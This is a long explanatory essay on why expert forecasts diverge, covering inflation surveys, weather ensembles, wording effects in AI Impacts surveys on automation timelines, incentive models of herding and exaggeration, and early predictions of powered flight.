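Forecasters had reason to disagree about inflation after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in August 1979. Inflation was then 11%, and over the next three years Volcker brought it down to 4% by restricting money and credit. Forecasters would predict a sharp fall if they expected the Federal Reserve to persist through a recession, but not if they expected it to give in.

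The clearest evidence of a split comes from consumers. Mankiw, Reis and Wolfers plotted the whole distribution of expected inflation from the Michigan Survey, which had about 2,350 answers a quarter in these years. As inflation fell, the distribution moved only slowly to lower values, flattened, and for a time had roughly two peaks. The surveys of professional forecasters had too few members for such a plot, so clusters among professionals remain a conjecture.

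Forecasts can also form two peaks when forecasters share the same theory. Mankiw and colleagues explain the peaks with a model in which people update their information only occasionally. Those who have updated recently expect much lower inflation, while the others still hold the expectations they had before Volcker. As more people update, the peak at higher inflation shrinks and the one at lower inflation grows. The model reproduces the broad course of events, although its peaks are too sharp.

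Outdated information is a less convincing explanation for disagreement among professionals, whose job was to follow the Federal Reserve. Rich and Tracy (2021) note that forecasters' lasting differences in uncertainty and disagreement challenge models based on outdated information. Doubt about policy is a plausible alternative. According to *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, American forecasters' uncertainty rose by about half a squared percentage point for each percentage point of expected inflation before 1992. Since then it has risen by only about a fifth as much, which the paper attributes to the Federal Reserve's greater credibility.

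If that is right, the rival models of 1979 were largely predictions of what Volcker would do. Two economists could agree completely about how high interest rates affect prices and still give forecasts many points apart if one doubted that the Federal Reserve would keep rates high.

### Weather ensembles

Weather forecasting is a useful comparison because physicists have known the equations that govern the movement of air since the nineteenth century. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, restarted a simple computer model of the weather from the middle of an earlier run, typing in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away, and by the second month of simulated weather the two no longer resembled each other. Lorenz had written every equation in the model, so ignorance of the mechanism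 did not cause the difference.

Runs of a weather model diverge because small differences in their starting conditions grow. If two runs begin 0.1 degrees apart and the difference doubles every two days, they are 3.2 degrees apart after ten days. Measurements ten times as accurate would delay this by less than a week, and by even less in the real atmosphere, because very small errors grow faster.

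The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces an ensemble, a set of about 50 runs of its model from slightly different starting points, all compatible with the observations. The Centre also varies some of the model's calculations at random, because the model can only approximate clouds and small-scale turbulence. Forecasters can be fairly confident when the runs give similar results, and less confident when they diverge.

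Over many forecasts, the standard deviation of a good ensemble's runs should be about as large as the root-mean-square error of their mean. Modern ensembles come close to this for large-scale pressure patterns but do less well for local weather near the ground, where the runs tend to be too similar.

Predicting the error on a particular day is much harder, even for a perfect ensemble. Suppose the standard deviation of the runs is 1 degree on half of all days and 2 degrees on the other half, and the actual errors follow normal distributions with the same standard deviations. The spread is then completely reliable, and the average size of the error is 0.8 degrees on the first kind of day and 1.6 on the second. But the correlation between the spread and the size of the error on individual days is only 0.39, because a forecast with a wide range can still turn out nearly right by luck. If the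 two standard deviations were 1 and 4 degrees, the correlation would be 0.56. With normal errors it cannot exceed √(2/π), or about 0.80, however much the spread varies. Correlations for real ensembles are often below 0.6, but a perfect ensemble can have a correlation that low too.

A single forecast from a panel of experts is also very weak evidence about whether spread predicts error, even if the spread was wide and the forecast turned out right, or the spread was narrow and the forecast turned out badly wrong.

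Unlike the rival opinions of a panel, the runs in an ensemble represent one forecasting centre's range of possible outcomes. In the vocabulary of the economic surveys, the ensemble is therefore a density forecast and its spread is uncertainty. Meteorologists chose the starting points and random variations to make the spread match the error, and they correct them when it doesn't. Nobody selected the ECB's 40 economists so that the differences between them would match their likely error, and a match would be surprising.

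### Uncertain outcomes and unknown mechanisms

The surveys and ensembles measure uncertainty about an outcome, which can be high even when people understand the mechanism. A meteorologist who cannot predict whether it will rain in Milan in three weeks can still remove the Alps from a weather model and work out how storms would then cross Europe. People can also make useful predictions without understanding the mechanism. Babylonian astronomers used a cycle of about 18 years to work out when lunar eclipses were possible, without a physical model of how the Sun, Earth and Moon move.

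Ignorance of a mechanism may not even show up directly in the forecasts. In the model behind *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, inflation can be above target because the central bank is sensibly letting part of a price shock pass through, or because the bank's real aim has drifted upwards without its staff noticing. Both explanations imply the same path for inflation, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and nobody, including the bank, could work out which is true from any amount of inflation data.

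A forecaster who doesn't know the explanation has no reason to widen a density forecast for that reason alone, since inflation would behave the same under either explanation. The doubt affects the forecast only indirectly, because an unknown number of firms and workers will stop relying on the target when they set prices and wages. The model assumes that the two explanations are indistinguishable. European forecasts have the shape it predicts, but other causes could produce that shape.

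Questions about what would happen under stated conditions come closer to testing understanding. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks forecasters what interest rate they would expect at various levels of inflation. The same paper reports that even with the level of inflation fixed, their answers differ persistently, by between 0.26 and 0.96 percentage points. But the question does not specify why inflation is at that level, so forecasters may differ because they imagine different causes, or because they expect the Federal Reserve to respond differently to the same cause.

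## When forecasters answer different questions

Questions about new technologies usually leave even more unspecified than the New York Fed's question about interest rates. Suppose two engineers agree about every detail of a city's planned bridge. Asked what year it will be finished, one says 2031, meaning the day people can first walk across, and the other says 2034, meaning the day it opens to traffic. They have chosen different milestones, or exact events whose dates are being forecast. They may also assume different conditions, for example if only one of them assumes the city will pay for night shifts. Their forecasts differ, but there is no disagreement in belief, which is the part of the spread that remains once everyone answers the same question and says what they believe. Forecasts of fusion power have the same problem, since a reactor that demonstrates the principle is a different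 milestone from one that sells electricity.

It is hard to know how much of the spread in real forecasts arises this way, because nobody can see what each forecaster had in mind. One way to find out is to give similar groups of people differently worded questions. The research group AI Impacts has done this in four surveys of AI researchers since 2016.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It offered most of them $50, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. For many questions, it randomly chose which version each person saw.

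*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) analyses forecasts of two very similar milestones. For the first, 1,714 researchers forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the second, another 774 forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

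An occupation is presumably either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks. But the forecasters expected it to come much later.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The researchers got these dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. They assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI. But someone who read "2047" in one newspaper and "2116" in another could easily conclude that AI researchers had split into two camps.

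The occupation dates are not very reliable. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, so their forecasts for the next century come from extending the fitted curves, which always reach 100% eventually, even for someone who thinks full automation will never happen. But the gap also appears in the raw answers. Among people who named the number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Most readers have probably only seen the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

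Surveys that change their wording from year to year have a similar problem. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that a 2019 follow-up by other researchers reworded many of the questions, which makes it hard to tell whether experts changed their opinions or were responding to the new wording.

All these dates are now outdated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and a review from April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), relied on the 2023 round. The 2023 survey's age doesn't weaken it as an experiment on wording.

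### A year or a probability

The survey also varied how people expressed their forecasts. Half of them named the years by which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability of the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for occupations). Someone with a definite probability distribution in mind would give consistent answers either way, since both sets of answers are points on the same cumulative probability curve.

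For the automation of every task, people who named years gave earlier forecasts than people who gave probabilities. The first group's curve reached 50% after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. In the raw answers, people who named a year typically said that the chance would reach 50% in 20 years, while people asked about 20 years typically answered 30%. Answers differed in the same direction in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. For occupations, the raw answers were closer, with a typical 10% chance after 40 years in one format and after 50 in the other.

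Probabilities of disaster depend on wording too. AI Impacts put three versions of a question about human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, to different people. The median was 5% when the cause was future advances in AI, and 10% when the cause was human inability to control future AI systems. This can't be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could lead to extinction. Perhaps naming a particular route to disaster made it easier to imagine. (In the third version, which added "within the next 100 years", the median was 5% again.)

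A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect. Some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts notes that researchers have seen this effect only once, and doubts that AI researchers who say 5% really mean something tiny. If the effect holds up more widely, much of the dispute about the odds of catastrophe could come from how surveys ask for small probabilities.

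### How much wording widens the answer

Adamczewski's analysis lets us compare the effect of wording with the differences between experts and with each expert's own uncertainty. The following figures come from people who answered by naming years.

| Years from 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer for a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Middle 70% of experts' answers for a 50% chance | 7 to 50 | 20 to 200 |
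| Median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance | 5 to 50 | 40 to 100 |

Changing "task" to "occupation" in the question multiplies the typical answer by 3.5. Among experts who read the same wording, the upper end of the range of answers is seven times the lower end for tasks and ten times for occupations. Within a typical expert's own range, the upper end is ten times the lower end for tasks, but only 2.5 times for occupations.

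These ratios suggest measuring the spread on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 10 to 20 years is the same as from 50 to 100. An ordinary average would be useless here, since a few enormous entries pushed the mean answer for occupations to 784,000 years. Suppose equal numbers of people answer each question, and the logarithms of their answers follow a normal distribution. The pooled variance then splits into a part between the two questions and a part within them:

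0.39 (between) + 1.07 (within) = 1.46.

On these assumptions, the choice between "task" and "occupation" accounts for about 27% of the spread, a large share for a change that should have made almost no difference. Still, nearly three-quarters of the spread is disagreement among people who read the same question.

Some of that remainder may come from different readings of the same words. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of people put the probability of every occupation being automated by 2080 or 2100 near zero, while another put it near 100%. The two clusters might have had rival theories of AI. But one could also have been thinking of what machines would be able to do, and the other of what employers and the law would let them do.

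### Explanations of the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave such different dates for the two milestones. They point out that only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People answering the occupations question may therefore have allowed for wars and other catastrophes. But this would explain a gap of 69 years only if respondents expected a disruption that would delay progress by decades and had read the instructions very closely.

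The earlier questions may have mattered more. People in the occupations group first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own. Someone who has just been thinking about surgery may notice obstacles that they would not think of when asked about "every task". In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have included physical work under occupations but not under tasks, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

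If any of these explanations is right, the two groups answered different questions, and the gap is little evidence of how well they understand AI. Another possible explanation is that many respondents had no settled forecast, and the wording helped them form one as they answered. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". This would suggest poor understanding, because someone with a worked-out account of how AI will develop ought to notice that the two milestones nearly coincide.

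The effect of answer format is good evidence that respondents' beliefs were at least partly unstable. Both formats used the same milestone, definition and condition, so different readings of "occupation" cannot explain the effect. Respondents also seem to have had little idea how their views compared with their colleagues'. In the 2023 survey, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task, and only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot".

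However, the unstable answers are forecasts of dates. A researcher may know very well how halving a neural network's training data affects it without ever having thought about when machines could replace surgeons. The survey also asked a question closer to understanding, about how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much funding, computing progress or other inputs. The answers varied widely for every input. But so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected misunderstandings, so the spread isn't clear evidence of a dispute about the mechanism either.

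Unstable answers are also common in surveys on other subjects. Jenke and King, in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, note that about 25% of respondents change their answer when asked an identical two-option question again. They ask whether respondents lack real preferences or researchers use flawed measures. If unstable answers are this common, they are fairly likely whether or not people understand the subject, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Random inconsistency would widen the spread of forecasts, but it would not obviously push one whole group towards later dates, as the answer format did.

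### Different assumed conditions

Forecasts of a date usually assume something about money, politics and the absence of war. A conditional forecast states such an assumption and says what will happen if it holds. Suppose both of the bridge engineers give an 80% chance that the bridge will open by 2034 with night shifts, and a 10% chance without them. If one thinks that night shifts are 90% likely, that engineer's overall forecast is

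0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%.

If the other engineer thinks they are only 20% likely, the same calculation gives 24%. The engineers agree about how to build a bridge and disagree only about what the city council will do.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Someone who expects governments to slow AI down could accept this conditional forecast and still predict a much later date.

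In a survey by the AI company Anthropic, 91% of the company's staff but only 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This is a correlation between answers, and most respondents were not experts, but it fits the idea that the two groups share a view of how automation affects jobs and disagree about how much automation is coming.

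Stating a condition can change a forecast considerably. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years' advances into two. Superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, gave 8%. Their figure apparently rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The report does not give the experts' figure under the same condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap remained.

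Sometimes the condition explains little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists and several other groups that ended in February 2026. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the economists' median forecast for the share of Americans in the labour force in 2050 was 59.2% with slow AI progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. But with rapid progress, the 10th and 90th percentiles were 45.5% and 61.0%, a range nearly four times the difference between the two medians. Most of the uncertainty about the share therefore remained after the survey specified the speed of AI progress.

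### A forecast of what panellists will say

In November 2025 a dispute arose over another survey by the same institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at that date, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

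Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. An election model that expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may well give that candidate an 80% chance of winning. One panellist might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to do so. Both could answer 23%. The second panellist could also answer 0%, because the question does not specify whether to give the average share or the most likely one.

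Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the institute's report, defended the design because scoring forecasts against the panel's later verdict can reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. Murphy also thought it fair to present the results as probabilities, provided the report said that they concerned the best-matching scenario. The expected share is a probability in one sense, since it is the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". But it is a probability about that panellist's judgement of AI progress, which depends on how they read the descriptions. By 2 December the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

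People read the descriptions differently. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to human-level AI and complained that the survey offered nothing slower. Murphy replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Two panellists who expected the same advances by 2030 could therefore choose different scenarios if they disagreed about what AI could do in 2025.

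## How incentives widen or narrow the spread

Forecasters answering exactly the same question can also give numbers they do not believe, as Rabi did in the Trinity betting pool. Professional forecasters, too, can gain by avoiding each other's numbers. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum (working paper 1997, journal publication 1999), models a whole profession behaving this way.

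### Forecasting for publicity

In the model, all the forecasters agree on the probability of every possible outcome and know what everyone else is forecasting. Their employers want accurate forecasts to help them plan, so a forecaster's pay falls with the square of the error. Employers also want the publicity that comes from being right. *Business Week*, for example, printed an article about the economist whose forecast for the previous year had come closest, and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* honoured its winner at an annual dinner. If several forecasters are right, their firms share the publicity. The press has little reason to embarrass the worst forecaster, so a large error brings no bad publicity.

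Suppose a forecaster names the number x. Let f(x) be the probability that x is right, and n(x) the number of forecasters who name it. Then

expected pay = base pay − s × (x − mean)² + b × P × f(x) / n(x).

Here "mean" is the mean of the shared probability distribution, and P is the total value of the publicity. The constants s and b measure how strongly pay depends on accuracy and publicity, respectively.

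If b is zero, forecasters are paid only for accuracy. Their expected pay is then highest when x equals the mean, so they all forecast the mean and the spread is zero, no matter how uncertain the outcome is.

If s is zero, only publicity pays, and everyone wants the number with the highest ratio of f(x) to n(x). Whenever one number has a higher ratio than another, people switch to it, which raises n(x) and brings the ratio down. They stop switching when the ratio is the same for every number. With N forecasters, this means that

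n(x) = N × f(x),

so the forecasts reproduce the shared probability distribution.

For example, suppose 50 forecasters agree that next year's growth will be 1% with probability 0.2, 2% with probability 0.5 and 3% with probability 0.3, and that those who turn out to be right share publicity worth $1 million equally. If they all say 2%, each has a 50% chance of receiving $20,000, worth $10,000 on average. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 30% chance of receiving the whole million, worth $300,000 on average. Forecasters therefore switch away from 2% until 10 of them say 1%, 25 say 2% and 15 say 3%. Every forecast is then worth $20,000 on average, and nobody can gain by switching.

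All 50 economists hold the same beliefs about growth, and each would privately give the same density forecast, though a newspaper might report that they were divided. The variance of their forecasts is 0.49, the same as the variance of growth, so the spread exactly measures uncertainty about the outcome. Unlike the spread in Lahiri and Sheng's model, this one consists entirely of uncertainty that all the forecasters share.

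When pay depends on both accuracy and publicity, the spread lies between these extremes. Suppose the forecasters also lose $20,000 for every squared percentage point between their forecast and the mean, which is 2.1%. Saying 3% now costs about $16,000 and saying 1% about $24,000. In the new equilibrium, 5 forecasters say 1%, 35 say 2% and 10 say 3%, and the variance falls to 0.29. The spread can therefore shrink because employers care more about accuracy, even if the forecasters' beliefs and uncertainty stay the same.

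Laster and colleagues also prove that in their model the variance of the forecasts never exceeds the variance of the outcome. Competition for publicity therefore cannot by itself explain the American inflation forecasts of 1979 to 1981, whose spread exceeded the forecasters' own uncertainty.

### The Blue Chip test

The model predicts that the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will make the most unusual forecasts. Laster and colleagues tested this on twenty years of *Blue Chip* surveys, with 1,197 forecasts of American growth by 129 firms. They expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for planning, to care most about accuracy, and independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, to care most about publicity.

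| Employer | Average distance from the consensus forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Econometric modelling firms | 0.43 |
| Others | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |

The order fits the prediction, and the independent forecasters were more than twice as far from the consensus as the corporations were. Most firms would have been more accurate if they had copied the consensus. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. None of the firms that beat it in the first half did so again in the second.

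Laster and colleagues call their evidence "necessarily indirect". The type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in forecasters' distance from the consensus. Independent forecasters also made the largest errors, as we would expect if they had worse information or too much faith in it. Economists with unusual opinions may also be more likely to set up their own firms.

Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the desktop card index. Journalists who want a range of views call economists known for extreme ones, whether or not those economists turn out to be right. This incentive to make extreme forecasts may matter more for distant technologies, because attention comes immediately, while a prize for accuracy might not come until most of the forecasters have retired.

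### Contests and reputations

The forecasters in Laster and colleagues' model have no private evidence. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies forecasters who do. It uses the signal model described earlier, in which public evidence has precision p and private evidence has precision q. If p and q are both 1, the public evidence points to growth of 2%, and one forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, that forecaster's honest forecast is the average, 3%.

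In a winner-take-all contest with very many entrants, this forecaster should say slightly more than 3%. The top of a bell curve is nearly flat, so a forecast slightly above the best guess is almost as likely to be right. It would also share the prize with fewer rivals, because their forecasts cluster around the public figure of 2%. When everyone reasons this way, the weight on private evidence rises from 50% to about 62%, and the forecaster says 3.24%.

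Now suppose there is no contest, but clients will later judge how good the forecaster's private evidence was. If they believe the forecast is honest, they can infer from a forecast of 3% that the private evidence pointed to 4%. The forecaster expects growth of 3%, so that evidence will probably look a point too high. The forecaster would look better informed if clients thought the evidence had pointed to 3%, and can give that impression by forecasting 2.5%. Concern for reputation therefore pulls the forecast towards the common view, even though the forecaster has not copied anybody.

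This works only while clients don't understand the incentive. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that once clients do, forecasters can no longer credibly reveal their exact evidence, and their forecasts become vague. In the simplest case, a forecaster can credibly reveal only whether the private evidence lies above or below the public figure. If forecasters in the example express this as a number, each gives either about 1.4% or about 2.6%, so the profession seems split into two camps even though its evidence varies smoothly.

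The table below gives the spread under each incentive, with p fixed at 1. In the reputation column, clients are assumed to take forecasts at face value.

| Private precision q | Uncertainty | Spread if honest | Spread in a contest | Spread under concern for reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In the middle row, the spread is about six times as wide in a contest as it is when forecasters protect their reputations, even though they hold the same beliefs in both cases. Incentives affect the spread less as forecasters' private evidence improves.

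Honest forecasts have the same spread in the top and bottom rows, but the spread of contest forecasts falls steadily as private evidence improves. A wide spread is therefore better evidence that forecasters know little about the outcome when they are competing for a prize than when they are reporting honestly, provided the reader knows they are competing.

The contest theory applies when rules fixed in advance reward the closest forecast and the public remembers who won but not the size of anyone's error. The reputation theory applies when clients and employers use everything they know after the event to judge a forecaster's talent. If they committed to judging only by the size of the error, forecasters would do best to report what they actually believe. Both theories also require public evidence, because without it forecasters have no common view to move towards or away from.

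Concern for reputation pulls forecasts towards the common view only if forecasters know little more about their own ability than their clients do. Forecasters who know they are good want to show it. Better-informed people have more reason to depart from the common view, so an extreme forecast can make a forecaster look well informed. This might explain why older forecasters deviated more from the consensus in research by Owen Lamont, which Ottaviani and Sørensen cite.

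Many forecasters want both to win and to look reliable. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) combined these motives in one model in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*. In their model, forecasters exaggerate if competition matters more to them, move towards the common view if reputation does, and are honest only if the two motives balance exactly.

### Herding and exaggeration in practice

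Economists call it herding when forecasters shade their forecasts towards the consensus, and anti-herding when they shade them away from it. A narrow spread is not enough to show herding, since shared evidence can also produce one. The forecasters' errors are better evidence. If forecasters are honest, their above-consensus forecasts should turn out too high about half the time. If those forecasts are too high more often than that, the forecasters have probably exaggerated.

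Most of the evidence on economic forecasts points to exaggeration. Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to 1,318 growth forecasts from *Business Week*'s annual survey between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, when an honest forecast would have given it 0.13. The variance of the forecasts depends on the square of this weight, so it was about four times what honest forecasts would have produced. But forecasters who sincerely overrate their own evidence would produce the same pattern, and differences in prior beliefs could also inflate the estimate.

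Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, found that forecasters exaggerated their differences on output growth and inflation except at the shortest horizon, where they tended to herd. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found anti-herding in forecasts of how many new homes builders would start. In Canada and the United States, stronger anti-herding went with less accurate forecasts.

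Secret forecasts are a useful comparison because nobody can win publicity with them. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) found that members of the American Survey of Professional Forecasters give too much weight to their own information and too little to information that everyone has. The Federal Reserve's staff forecast many of the same quantities, but the bank keeps their forecasts secret for five years. For most quantities, the staff's forecasts had neither bias.

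Gemmi and Valchev use a model of these incentives to estimate that the spread of forecasts for real output growth would fall from 0.92 to 0.41 if everyone reported what they believed. By this estimate, differences in belief account for less than half of the spread. However, their model assumes that forecasters are rational and differ only in their information, which rules out overconfidence and rival theories of the economy as sources of the extra spread. The comparison with the Federal Reserve is also imperfect, because staff who prepare one forecast together may correct each other's overconfidence.

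The American survey does not publish forecasters' names alongside their numbers, but forecasters often seem to submit numbers they have already prepared for publication elsewhere. Gemmi and Valchev report that when the ECB asked members of its own anonymous survey about this, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they sent in their latest available forecast instead of preparing a new one. Competition for attention may therefore account for some of the spread in both surveys.

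When forecasters exaggerate their private evidence, their forecasts can spread further apart while the average becomes more accurate. Honest forecasters all rely on the same public evidence, so their average gives it too much weight. If each exaggerates their private evidence, the average moves closer to what the combined evidence supports, and the individual errors largely cancel. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that honest reporting would raise the squared error of the average forecast for real output growth from 0.78 to 1.14.

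Some apparent evidence of herding comes from faulty tests. Clements (2018), in *Do macroforecasters herd?*, showed that the usual tests can detect herding where there is none, for example when forecasters differ because of random noise. If a slip makes one forecast too high, the forecaster's next one will probably be closer to the average, even if they never look at anyone else's numbers. The paper did not find support for herding in American inflation and growth forecasts from 1981 to 2013.

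In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt's evidence of herding in forecasts of nine currencies depends on which consensus they use. When they compared forecasters' revisions with the current consensus, 86% of cases looked like herding, but only 44% did when they used the previous consensus. Their other tests pointed more often to anti-herding, and they attribute most of the differences between forecasters to different views, noise and individual errors.

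The evidence about stock analysts is more mixed. In Marinovic and colleagues' review, two studies of analysts' forecasts found exaggeration, the results of a study of their recommendations were consistent with herding, and less experienced analysts seemed to herd more. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage firms as a natural experiment. In its theory, adding forecasters narrows the spread if they want to stay close to one another and widens it if they want to stand out. The study found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. Since the direction of the bias depends on the profession, no standard correction can convert the spread of published forecasts into a measure of how much forecasters' beliefs differ.

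An experiment could help distinguish strategic forecasting from sincere overconfidence. Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, designed one in which a random group of German forecasters learn what share of their peers gave a lower growth forecast last time. If they then change their forecasts, the direction should help show whether they want to stand out or fit in.

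### Forecasters who want a particular answer

Some forecasters benefit from a particular forecast even if it is neither accurate nor unusual. Laster and colleagues cite Takatoshi Ito's finding that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would help the forecaster's employer. Exporters and importers benefit from opposite movements in the exchange rate, so wishful thinking would make their forecasts differ even if they had the same evidence.

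If everyone on a panel benefits from the same answer, their forecasts all shift in the same direction, and the spread may not change. Stock analysts, for instance, have reason to be optimistic about companies that might hire their employer as an investment bank. Similar pressures could affect the dates that fusion companies give investors or that officials give for a vaccine. Incentives can therefore produce a wide spread among people who agree, as with the 50 growth forecasters, or similar forecasts from people who privately disagree or know very little.

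## Powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction

Once an invention exists, people can check which forecasters understood it. Powered flight is a good case because eminent people argued about its prospects in print and the Wright brothers left a record of what they knew at each stage.

### Forecasts from 1896 to 1903

In December 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin declined an invitation to join Britain's Aeronautical Society, writing that he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning. Earlier that year Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-driven model for about three-quarters of a mile. Langley wrote in *McClure's Magazine* in 1897 that the "universal highway overhead" would soon open.

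H. G. Wells predicted in *Anticipations* (1901) that a successful aeroplane would very probably fly before 1950. In December 1901, George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, wrote in the *North American Review* that confident predictions of success were unwarranted, if not absurd. Octave Chanute, a retired railway engineer who had written the standard survey of flying experiments, was more hopeful. He told an audience of engineers in September 1901 that people might eventually fly, at least for limited purposes, once somebody solved the problem of stability.

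The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in the same month, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, that a machine able to carry even one man would require a new metal or a new force. On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-sized machine crashed into the Potomac, a *New York Times* editorial predicted that a working flying machine would take one to ten million years.

The best-informed forecast was also far too late. In 1908 Wilbur Wright confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901, on the way home from a disappointing summer, that man would not fly for fifty years. He said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since (*Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, Today in Science History). The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives two other versions of the remark, "not within our lifetime" and, as Orville remembered it, not within a thousand years. The forecasts attributed to this one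 remark therefore differ by as much as twentyfold.

These forecasters were addressing several different questions. Only Wells, Wilbur Wright and the *New York Times* gave dates, and the newspaper was joking. It supposed that birds had needed between 1,000 and 10,000 years to evolve flight, and allowed engineers a thousand times as long. Melville criticised confidence, so someone who thought flight by 1910 was likely but not certain could have agreed with him. Chanute's doubts were partly about whether flight would be useful. Newcomb also treated usefulness as a separate question, arguing that a Bostonian with wings would hardly reach New York faster or more cheaply than by train.

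Newcomb's denial that flight was possible was a conditional forecast, because it assumed known materials and known forces. In October 1903 he called his case against long flights a "demonstration". Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled that verdict in 1911, when an aviator had just made such a flight. Yet according to Today in Science History, Newcomb also wrote in the 1903 article that the twentieth century would quite likely see the discovery of forces that let people fly between continents faster than birds.

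Wells and Wilbur Wright gave almost the same date, although one was a novelist and the other had just flown the largest glider anyone had ever tried. Nobody could have told from the dates which of them knew more about flying.

### Lift, power and control

Wilbur Wright, who spoke at the same meeting as Chanute, divided the problem of flight into three parts in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). A flying machine needs wings to hold it up, an engine and propeller to drive it forward, and a way to balance and steer.

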